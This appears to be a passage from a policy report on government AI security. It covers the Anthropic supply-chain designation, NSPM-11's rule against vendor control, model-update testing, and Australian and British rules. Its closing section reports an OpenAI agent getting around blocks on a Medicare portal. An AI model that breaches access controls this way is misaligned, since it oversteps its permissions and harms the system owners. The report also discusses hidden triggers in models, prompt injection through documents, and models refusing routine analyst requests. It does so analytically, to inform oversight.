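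| Can a safeguard block requests as they arrive? | Yes, and the vendor can change its rules | No, or the agency controls it | A monitor records risk scores, but it cannot intervene and Anthropic cannot see the scores |
| What happens if a user attempts a forbidden task? | The model or a filter refuses | The model may comply, in breach of the contract | Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing the usage policy |

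A vendor could cut off an agency within minutes if it hosts the model, but a fixed copy on the agency's own servers would keep working, as a downloaded Chinese model does. Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, so it might never learn that someone had broken its policy.

The department's stronger argument concerns updates. Each new version of Claude is a newly trained model, and Anthropic could train the next one to refuse more requests, or not deliver it. The D.C. Circuit observed that the department cannot rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". The court was concerned that Anthropic could use training to enforce its contract in later versions, even if the version then in use did not enforce it.

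Lin answered that the department and cloud providers test every new model before use. Testing should catch a model that openly refuses to help with targeting, but it is much less reliable against a deliberately hidden trigger, as the tests of Chinese models illustrate. That weakness applies to every supplier, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Only the department's distrust was specific to Anthropic. The company's refusal to sign was good evidence that it might withhold a future version, but not that it would secretly sabotage one.

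### Designation as an enforcement tool

A designation is attractive to an agency because it takes effect faster than ordinary contract remedies and applies to a product throughout the supply chain. Terminating a contract affects only that contract. Before debarring a company, which bars it from government contracts, an agency normally gives it notice and a chance to respond. An agency that discovers a supplier has planted malicious code may have good reason not to wait.

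The speed of a designation also makes it a powerful bargaining threat. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the Secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat". Her warning is consistent with the February ultimatum, in which Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic if it refused. A smaller company that depended on defense work might accept terms it considered unsafe because it could not survive months of litigation.

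The department has a legitimate interest in AI that works when needed, and the June 2026 presidential memorandum made limits on vendor control a broader policy. The contract for a particular purchase can provide much of the assurance the department needs. An agency can require a copy of the model on servers the vendor cannot reach, the right to approve every update, a list of tasks the model has been trained to refuse, and permission to keep running the last approved version while the agency changes suppliers. If a vendor rejects those terms, the agency can buy elsewhere. These terms would not have resolved the dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance, but they would have made clear whether Anthropic could do more than object to a forbidden use.

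## The 2026 presidential memorandum on AI in national security

On June 5, 2026, three months after the Department of Defense designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which replaced President Biden's 2024 memorandum, NSM-25. NSPM-11 made it policy for every agency that runs national security systems to limit vendor control. It directs agencies, not companies, so a vendor has new duties only once an agency writes them into a contract. It also creates no rights enforceable in court.

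### The security duties

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to adopt AI faster, adapt commercial and open-source products, ensure that these products are secure and reliable, and hold commanders and agency heads accountable for how they use them.

Most of the memorandum's security duties fall under assurance. Agencies must use rigorous measures, including testing, to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of their AI systems, the same three aims as in FISMA. The systems must also be "controllable", meaning people can monitor them and correct them when necessary, and "robust", meaning they keep working in conditions their designers did not plan for. The memorandum's definition of AI security covers chips, data pipelines, models and applications. It sets no thresholds for meeting these requirements and leaves the test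 methods to later documents.

### The rule against vendor control

Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary "possesses the capability" to disable, degrade, or prevent the use of an AI system that US personnel depend on for their missions, or to materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

The rule covers what a company is able to do, regardless of its intentions. A model that runs on the vendor's servers seems to break the rule even if the vendor has promised never to switch the model off. But agencies may comply "through contractual clauses or other means", and a clause only makes a shutdown a breach of contract. A clause may be enough for a translation tool that an analyst could do without for a week. For a system that commanders use during an operation, the agency needs a copy on servers the vendor cannot reach, because a lawsuit would not restore the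 system in time.

It is also unclear whether government approval can permit a shutdown or only a modification. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes a ban on disabling, degrading or modifying a system "without prior approval". On that reading, a vendor could take a system offline for maintenance if the agency agreed.

It is less clear whether the rule covers refusals that the vendor trained into a model. Under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning in the Anthropic case, these refusals deny the user a function, so the rule may cover them even if the vendor has changed nothing since delivery. An agency could avoid most of this dispute by testing for refusals before accepting a model.

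### Termination and waivers

Agency heads must end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four policies. They can terminate for default, if the contractor failed to meet its obligations, or for convenience, which requires no fault. Termination for default will be difficult unless the contract already contains the duty the company broke. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) predicts that agencies will turn the four policies into contract requirements.

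The wording suggests that a single incident is not enough, but the memorandum does not specify how many make a pattern. The policies also go well beyond security and include bans on ideological bias and unlawful surveillance, so a company could lose its contracts over a model's answers as well as over a shutdown.

The order extends to contracts on which such a company is only a subcontractor. A software company whose product runs on another developer's model could therefore lose its contract because of that developer's conduct, though it would probably try to switch models first.

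An agency head may grant a waiver of up to one year if the relationship is necessary for national security. Permitted reasons include urgent operations, testing and sharing threat intelligence. For example, an agency that needs eight months to replace a model that sorts satellite images could use a waiver to keep the model running in the meantime, with extra safeguards and closer oversight. The agency head must report the waiver in writing to the president's national security and science advisers within 30 days and cannot delegate this task. The memorandum has no rule on renewals, so it is unclear whether the one-year limit is firm.

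### The follow-up documents

The president gave agencies 90 days for some tasks and 120 days for others:

| Task | Due in 2026 | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Governance policy for AI in national security systems | September 3 | Apparently unpublished |
| Update to the directive on autonomous weapons | September 3 | Apparently unpublished |
| Classified annex | September 3 | Secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is complete |
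| Baseline AI security practices | October 3 | White House officials review them before publication |
| Standard testing methods | October 3 | Same kind of review, and parts may stay classified |
| Partnerships to secure AI companies | October 3 | No duty to publish the agreements |

The October deadlines for the security practices and testing methods are for sending them to the White House, so agencies could have met both without releasing anything to the public.

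The governance policy matters most for how agencies may use AI. OMB's M-25-21 does not cover AI in national security systems, and NSPM-11 canceled NSM-25 and its "associated guidance". The Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), which sets security rules for these systems, was supposed to write the new policy with OMB and keep it as close to M-25-21 as appropriate. Until it appears, outsiders have no current government-wide policy to consult on which uses of AI in these systems need extra review.

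The president listed several kinds of help that the government may offer willing companies through the partnerships, including threat intelligence, joint attack exercises, help with vetting staff and better protection for data centers. One aim is to stop malicious distillation. Some cooperation already existed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes an arrangement between the NSA and Anthropic that embeds cleared AI specialists to evaluate and harden commercial models.

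Agencies have also reorganized. ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026) reports that the NSA planned to start setting up an AI mission center in October and to have its new structure fully working in January 2027. The CIA has opened a single office for dealing with companies. These changes may speed up purchases, but they don't impose security requirements on vendors.

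### How agencies secure these systems meanwhile

Agencies must still follow the ordinary security rules for national security systems, which the president reorganized a week later in a second memorandum. MeriTalk dates it to June 12. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) re-establishes the CNSS with four members, from the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies, OMB and the NSA. Agencies must follow the committee's directives, and where it has no rule, NIST's standards apply as a minimum. The NSA's director, as National Manager, can also issue emergency directives in response to a serious threat, including for systems that a contractor runs on an agency's behalf. The director could presumably use one to have an agency disconnect a compromised model.

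The committee's instruction on choosing controls is CNSSI 1253. CNSS's *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022) adopts NIST's catalog but drops the high water mark rule that civilian agencies follow. An agency keeps separate ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability, and selects controls for each. Take a model that summarizes secret reports for analysts:

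| | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency's ratings | High | Moderate | Low |
| Controls under the civilian rule | High | High | High |
| Controls under CNSSI 1253 | High | Moderate | Low |

The agency can therefore guard the reports strictly without paying for a backup site that the analysts don't need. If commanders started using the same model during operations, the agency would have to raise the availability rating.

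The committee also assumes in its baselines that insider threats exist and that advanced attackers may already be inside the system. This assumption is sensible but hard to reconcile with NSPM-11's requirement that no adversary be able to degrade a system. An agency can work toward meeting that requirement but could hardly certify that it has.

The baselines do not address the handling of classified information, which a separate Classified Systems Overlay covers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission lists the overlay next to CNSSI 1253 in its *Authorizing Official Program Guidance Documents*.

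CNSSI 1253 may change soon. NSPM-12 canceled the 1990 directive under which the committee issued it, but the president told the committee to review its existing policies instead of canceling them all. The review was due by September 10, and the committee has 90 days after finishing it to withdraw or revise any policies that no longer fit. If it finished on September 10, that period ends on December 9.

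Classified systems also depend on cleared staff and isolated networks, both of which impact level 6 requires of cloud services. Isolation keeps out most attackers and stops a vendor from changing a model over the internet. Prompt injections can still get in, because intelligence agencies deliberately collect documents that adversaries wrote.

A cross-domain solution is a controlled connection that lets files move between networks with different classification levels, and it typically inspects whatever passes through. Under NSPM-12, the NSA's director sets the requirements for these connections through the committee and tests products before they go on the approved list.

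In April 2024, the NSA's AI Security Center published advice on deploying AI systems that another organization built. The NSA wrote it for owners of national security systems and for defense contractors, according to Risk and Resilience Hub's *Guidance systems NSA releases new guidelines to boost AI system security*. Industrial Cyber's *New NSA guidance identifies need to update AI systems* explains that organizations should adapt the practices to their own uses and threats, since not every practice suits every environment. The advice has less force than a directive from the committee.

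### A vendor updates a model on a classified network

Suppose the vendor of the summarizing model has trained a better version and wants to replace the one on the agency's secret network.

The vendor first tells the agency what has changed. NSPM-11 requires that the government know about and approve any material modification, but it does not define "material" or name the approving official. The safest practice is to treat every new set of weights as material. The official who signed the system's authorization to operate is the natural choice to decide.

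The file then has to reach the network, either through an approved cross-domain product or on a drive that cleared staff carry in. Once it arrives, the agency checks the file's digital fingerprint against the vendor's. The vendor should send the fingerprint by a different route, because an attacker who could swap the file might otherwise swap the fingerprint too.

Next the agency tests the new version on a separate machine, giving the old and new versions the same tasks. Imagine that it uses 400 routine requests, and the old version declines 4 of them while the new one declines 36:

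4 ÷ 400 = 1%  36 ÷ 400 = 9%

The new version may write better summaries, but it would fail analysts nine times as often. The agency can refuse the update and ask the vendor for an explanation. It should also test both versions on documents with hidden instructions, because a model that follows instructions more closely may also follow an attacker's.

If the new version passes, the agency can first give it to a small group of analysts and watch for problems. It should keep the old weights, settings and connecting software so that it can switch back within minutes. It also needs a license that lets it keep running the old version. Otherwise, the vendor could force an update by ending the old license, which is the kind of control the president wanted to prevent.

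| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| Approval before installation | NSPM-11 requires it for material changes |
| Controlled transfer | Rules for cross-domain products under NSPM-12 |
| Integrity check | NSPM-11 requires protection of integrity; the fingerprint is an inference |
| Retesting | NSPM-11 requires testing; a full retest for every update is an inference |
| Monitoring | NSPM-11 requires that people can monitor the system; the small first group is an inference |
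| Rollback | An inference from the duties on availability and corrective action |

Rolling back an update that also fixed a security flaw brings the flaw back. Rollback also doesn't undo the work already done with the new version. The Department of Defense's September instruction partly addresses this problem for software. MeriTalk reports that it requires development teams to record which models and versions they used to generate or test code. If a version turns out to be faulty, the department can find the programs written with it.

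### What changed from the 2024 memorandum

The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) was more specific than NSPM-11 about some security matters but had no rule against vendor control.

| | NSM-25 (2024) | NSPM-11 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum security practices | The National Manager had 150 days to issue them, and agencies had to follow them | Several agencies draft them in 120 days for White House review |
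| Model weights | Named as critical technical artifacts that the government must guard against losing | Covered as part of AI models, without separate mention |
| Vendor's power to disable or change a system | No rule | Prohibited |
| Help for AI companies | Assistance as necessary, and a list of weak points in the supply chain | Partnerships, including help with vetting and data center security |
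| Risky uses | A framework with prohibited and high-impact uses | A governance policy still to come |

NSPM-11 may have left a temporary gap in security guidance because it canceled guidance associated with NSM-25 before agencies had written the replacement. The canceled guidance could include any minimum practices that the National Manager issued under NSM-25, but NSPM-11 does not list the canceled documents.

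The 2024 memorandum, NSM-25, expressly left it to each national security agency to evaluate the AI it was considering for its own use. NIST's role was to lead voluntary tests of models before their public release. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the NSA, writes that the Biden administration routed tests of frontier models through NIST and that Trump's approach brings testing in-house, but the change is smaller than this may suggest. NSPM-11 adds common test methods and plans for a shared test range, which could spare agencies from repeating each other's work.

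### The administration's reasons and its critics

The administration said that NSM-25 had burdened agencies with "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single vendors. It wants agencies to quickly adopt advanced models from several companies. According to its fact sheet, eight companies agreed in May to put their AI on the department's classified networks. Having several suppliers makes it less damaging if one withdraws, but it also means that agencies have more models to test and attackers have more companies to target.

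NSM-25, the 2024 memorandum, called for a competitive market and a wide range of AI systems, so its text gives little support to the complaint about single vendors. Agencies may still have come to depend on single vendors in practice. NSM-25 also told agencies to speed up the approval of AI for national security systems, so the two presidents differed less on speed than the administration suggests.

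Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, likewise sees more continuity than change. He and Nguyen are fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank that takes no position of its own. They assess the memorandum separately in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Horowitz approves of the emphasis on human accountability but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry it out. He also asks how the country gains from losing a leading AI company's technology. Nguyen thinks the ban on vendor "kill switches" settles who controls a deployed system, but not who decides what the system may lawfully do.

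The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, objects mainly to the loss of protections for people's rights. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) points out that NSM-25 came with a framework that prohibited some uses of AI and required extra checks for others, while NSPM-11 has no such framework. EPIC also criticizes NSPM-11's references to the privacy of "American citizens", because noncitizens in the United States have rights too. The same passage requires agencies to respect the Constitution, without limiting that duty to citizens, so the wording may change less than EPIC fears.

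EPIC's first objection is stronger. The overdue governance policy could restore many of the checks if it follows M-25-21 closely, but the president required consistency only "to the extent appropriate". Small Wars Journal adds that the memorandum creates no dedicated oversight or reporting to enforce its promises on censorship, bias and surveillance, leaving enforcement to commanders and agency heads.

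Nguyen wants Congress to write the main parts of the memorandum into the defense and intelligence bills, including the assurance rules, the surveillance ban and money for independent testing. A statute would give vendors and agencies more certainty, since a later president could cancel NSPM-11 as easily as Trump canceled NSM-25.

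## Australian and British rules for government AI

Australia and the United Kingdom also buy most of their AI from private companies, many of them American. Like the United States, both governments mainly direct their own departments and bind suppliers through contracts. They differ in how much of their guidance is specific to AI and in how much departments may decide for themselves.

Suppose a benefits agency in each country buys the same assistant. It searches claim records and drafts letters, which staff check and send. An American company developed the language model, which runs in a commercial cloud.

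### Whom the Australian rules bind

Australia's Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF) sets security requirements for government bodies. The Department of Home Affairs revises it every year and issued the current release on July 1, 2026 (Department of Home Affairs, *PSPF Annual Release*, 2026). The requirements are mandatory for "non-corporate Commonwealth entities", which means most departments and agencies (the law firm Mallesons, *The Protective Security Policy Framework has been updated*). The guidelines that accompany the release are optional (Department of Home Affairs, *PSPF Guidelines 2026*).

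Home Affairs can also issue directions, similar to CISA's binding operational directives, that the head of each entity must follow. Its *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF* lists one from February 4, 2025, that requires entities to block DeepSeek's products, applications and web services and remove any they find. The US order for civilian agencies came almost 18 months later. The Australian direction does not bind state governments, so Victoria wrote its own guideline, *Direction on the use of DeepSeek products, applications and web services*. It covers anything DeepSeek supplies "directly or indirectly", which might include a product that another company built on DeepSeek's model.

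A 2024 direction requires Australian government entities to look for foreign ownership, control or influence when they buy technology. Home Affairs has done part of this work centrally for generative AI. The department's *OFFICIAL Information Use with Generative Artificial Intelligence* allows entities to put routine government information, marked OFFICIAL, into products from OpenAI, Anthropic or certified hosting companies without a further foreign-ownership assessment. Entities must assess any other provider first. The US Department of Defense, by contrast, has designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

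### AI controls in the Information Security Manual

The technical detail is in the Information Security Manual (ISM), a catalog of controls comparable to NIST's SP 800-53. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber and signals intelligence agency, writes the manual and describes it as "considered advice" in *Using the cyber security framework* (2026). The manual isn't law. It applies to federal entities through the PSPF and to companies only through their contracts, as the consultancy Cybernion explains in *What is the ISM* (2026).

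The Australian Signals Directorate revises its *Information security manual* several times a year. Its *Information security manual September 2026 changes* (2026) adds a set of controls for AI agents. NIST has only planned a report on that subject. Each agent needs its own identity, separate from any employee's account. An agency must keep a register of its agents that records each one's owner, purpose, credentials, tools and data access. A person must approve sensitive or high-impact actions.

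Another new control limits what an agent can do on someone's behalf. The agent may use a tool only as far as both the user's permissions and its own allow:

agent's effective permissions = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions

If a case officer can read and change 40 claims, and the assistant can read every claim in the office but change none, the assistant can read only those 40 when working for the officer and can't change any. This limit guards against the "confused deputy" problem. NIST's principles on agent identity take a similar approach, but ASD has made this a control that an assessor can check.

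On prompt injection, ASD's *Guidelines for software development* (2026) advise agencies to validate and clean the material an agent retrieves, but warn that this cannot make the material trustworthy. Agencies must therefore treat a claimant's email as untrusted even after screening, and prevent it from changing the assistant's permissions or approval rules. The guidelines also prohibit training on an organization's data without the data owner's explicit consent, and require deletion of prompts and outputs when a user removes a chat.

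Another control could change which product the agency buys. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD)'s *Guidelines for system hardening* (2026) bar AI applications that process classified data from directly accessing public sources, for example through web searches. ASD applies this rule from OFFICIAL: Sensitive upward, only one level above routine information. Claim records would probably be OFFICIAL: Sensitive, so the agency would have to turn off the assistant's web search. FedRAMP, by contrast, has certified a service whose main attraction is live web search.

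### Independent assessment under IRAP

In the Infosec Registered Assessors Program (IRAP), an independent assessor compares a system with the manual. Cybernion's *IRAP and the Hosting Certification Framework* reports that outsourced IT and cloud services must be assessed if they hold OFFICIAL: Sensitive, PROTECTED or SECRET data, and reassessed within 24 months. Sensitive government data must also be hosted by a certified company. As with FedRAMP, the agency itself must still authorize the system.

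The benefits agency would therefore need both a certified host and an IRAP assessment. It could not rely on Home Affairs' acceptance of OpenAI and Anthropic, because that covers only OFFICIAL information. Some AI vendors have already completed an IRAP assessment. H2O.ai announced in *H2O.ai Completes IRAP Assessment at PROTECTED Level* that its assessment covered predictive, generative and agentic AI.

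IRAP assessments are slow to reflect changes in the manual. A new edition does not invalidate an existing assessment, and assessors apply the latest edition only at the next assessment, according to Cybernion's *ISM June 2026 changes* (2026). If an assessor finished reviewing the assistant in August 2026, it might be August 2028 before anyone outside the agency checked it against the September controls on agents. The agency's own tests should partly fill this gap. ASD now recommends vulnerability assessments and penetration tests before deployment, before significant changes and at least every six months, instead of once a year.

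### The British code and the mandatory processes

Britain has a code written for AI security, but the rules that bind its departments are mostly general ones:

| Instrument | Content | Departments | Suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI (January 2025) | 13 principles, from design to disposal | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | European standard based on the code | Voluntary | Voluntary unless a contract requires it |
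| Secure by Design | Ten principles for building and running digital services | Mandatory for central government | Through contracts |
| GovAssure | Reviews of critical systems | Mandatory for central government | No direct duty |
| JSP 936 (November 2024) | Directive on dependable AI in defense | Mandatory in the Ministry of Defence | Through contracts |

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the code and took it to ETSI, a European standards body. ETSI issued it as a technical specification in 2025 and announced a full European standard based on it in January 2026. A buyer can cite the standard as a precise requirement in a contract. The word "shall" in the code marks what a company must do to claim that it follows the code, so it creates no legal duty.

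For the assistant, the code would divide the work between the model's developer and the organization that operates the system. The developer would publish cryptographic fingerprints of model components so that others could check them. Both would control access to the model and its data and test the system before release. They would treat a major update as a new version and test it again. In the United States, GSA's clause gives an agency 30 days' notice of a new model but does not require anyone to test it in that time.

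Secure by Design applies whether or not a system contains AI. A department that builds or buys an AI assistant must make someone responsible for its security risks, assess threats from the start of the project and continue checking after launch. The department has considerable freedom to choose safeguards, so two departments could configure the same assistant quite differently.

Departments can add their own AI rules. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays most British benefits, has an *Artificial Intelligence security policy* for its staff and contractors. The policy covers all AI tools, sets out acceptable use and makes users accountable for checking the results. A separate policy covers suppliers that use AI in their work for the department.

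Under GovAssure, a department identifies its critical systems and assesses them against the Cyber Assessment Framework of the National Cyber Security Centre, part of Britain's signals intelligence agency. An independent reviewer then checks the assessment, and the department draws up an improvement plan. The assistant would be reviewed only if the department had included the system it belonged to. A drafting tool might easily be left out, even if it could read every claim record.

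If the Ministry of Defence bought the assistant for its own personnel records, JSP 936 would also apply. It requires the ministry's organizations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI and to manage risks throughout a system's life. It covers safety, ethics and legal compliance as well as security, so it is closer to a general AI policy than a catalog of controls. A supplier must meet its requirements when the ministry writes them into the contract.

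### The same assistant in both countries

| | Australia | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Own identity for the agent, with permissions limited by the user's | Access controls under the code; the department decides the details |
| Supplier checks | Foreign-ownership assessment, with some providers already accepted | The department's own checks |
| Data location | A certified host for sensitive data | No blanket rule that routine data must stay in the country |
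| Testing | Before deployment and every six months, plus IRAP | As the department decides, with retesting after major updates under the code |
| Incident reporting | Agencies report to ASD | Serious personal data breaches go to the data protection regulator within 72 hours |
| Power to stop use | Home Affairs can order removal across the federal government | The department can stop using it; ministers can debar a supplier |

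Home Affairs' list of certified hosting providers in Australia includes Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, so certification does not require Australian ownership. Australia, like the United States, relies on a shared list of hosts, whereas British departments have to do more of the checking themselves.

ASD requires an agency to keep its own log when a service provider enters the agency's systems, and the provider must not be able to change or delete that log. GSA's clause lacks this safeguard. The rule covers only the agency's systems, so if the assistant's model runs on the developer's servers, the agency still depends on the developer to report who looked at its prompts.

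The US, Australian and British governments can all exclude a supplier on security grounds. Under Britain's Procurement Act 2023, ministers can put a company on a debarment list for national security reasons. The US designation of Anthropic is unusual because it targeted a domestic company.

### Protection of model weights

Neither country appears to require specific protection against the theft of model weights. The Australian Signals Directorate tells organizations to verify the source and integrity of a model's weights, which can reveal tampering but does not prevent copying. It also recommends limiting the number of queries and tells developers not to reveal a model's exact confidence scores. These two measures make it harder to clone a model's behavior from its answers, but they do not stop someone with access to the server from copying the weights.

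The British code addresses weights more directly and calls for developers to put proportionate protections in place where weights could be confidential. But it is voluntary and has no scale like RAND's five security levels, so developers largely decide what is proportionate. Neither country seems to have an equivalent of Section 1513 of the 2026 US defense act, which requires the Department of Defense to write binding rules for weights.

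An Australian or British agency that rents an American model usually does not hold the model's weights, so strict rules for the agency's own servers would do little to secure the assistant in the example. The agency could ask about the developer's security before signing a contract, but a single benefits agency probably has little leverage over a large AI company.

### What the audits found

Of 100 Australian government entities that assessed themselves against the PSPF for 2024–25, 92% reported effective compliance overall and 79% reported it for technology, according to IDM's *Legacy IT Still Blocking Government Cyber Uplift*. All 100 reported full compliance with the DeepSeek direction. The IDM article summarizes two reports, which GovTech Review's *Cybersecurity in federal agencies improving but more work needed* (2026) dates to February 2026.

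ASD's figures on actual safeguards are much worse, with only 22% of government entities reaching the second maturity level on all of the Essential Eight, a set of basic protections that includes patching and multi-factor login. That level has been mandatory for non-corporate entities since July 2022. The share was 25% in 2023 and 15% in 2024, but ASD tightened the requirements in November 2023, so the drop does not necessarily mean that security got worse. Only 34% of entities reached the required level for multi-factor login, which alone kept most entities from reaching that level on all eight.

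The 92% and 22% figures measure different things and cover different groups of entities, but an agency can apparently be "effective" under the PSPF while lacking a basic safeguard that an AI assistant depends on. An attacker who can log in as a case officer can reach that officer's claims even if the agent's permissions are limited.

Britain's National Audit Office reported in January 2025 that GovAssure's independent assessments of 58 critical systems in 2023–24 had found significant security gaps, including weaknesses in basic controls. Departments were also using at least 228 outdated systems in March 2024, and the government did not know how vulnerable these were to attack. One in three government cyber security posts was vacant or filled by temporary staff. The government responded in January 2026 with a Government Cyber Action Plan, which included a new central unit and more than £210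 million in funding.

Australia and Britain measured different systems in different ways, so these findings do not show that Britain is less secure. They suggest, as does the US experience with defense contractors, that governments learn more when someone other than the respondent checks the answers. None of the figures measures how well an agency protects its AI systems in particular.

### An AI agent as the intruder

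An incident on June 18, 2026, tested Australia's reporting rules. An OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine got around blocks on a Medicare statistics portal, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that personal Medicare details did not appear to be affected.

OpenAI discovered the breach in August but did not notify the government until September 10, when it wrote to a public inbox at a social services department. ASD learned of the breach five days later, according to The Queenslander's *AI breach prompts leaders to hit refresh on old tech* (2026). OpenAI was not working for the Australian government at the time, so a contract clause with a 72-hour deadline, like GSA's, would not have covered the incident. Agencies' own reporting is also incomplete, as only 35% told ASD about at least half of their incidents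 in the previous year.

On September 30, the Australian government ordered every department to replace old systems faster, starting with the most important. A stocktake of these systems is due within six months (iTnews, *Home Affairs orders gov-wide 'legacy' system stocktake within six months*). The order appears to be Direction 002-2026, which Home Affairs lists as a measure against "AI-enabled risks". Home Affairs had already told agencies that they did not need the most advanced AI models to defend themselves and should fix basic weaknesses first (iTnews, *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*). One of those weaknesses was the old Medicare portal, which the government now plans to replace by moving its data to a better-protected site.
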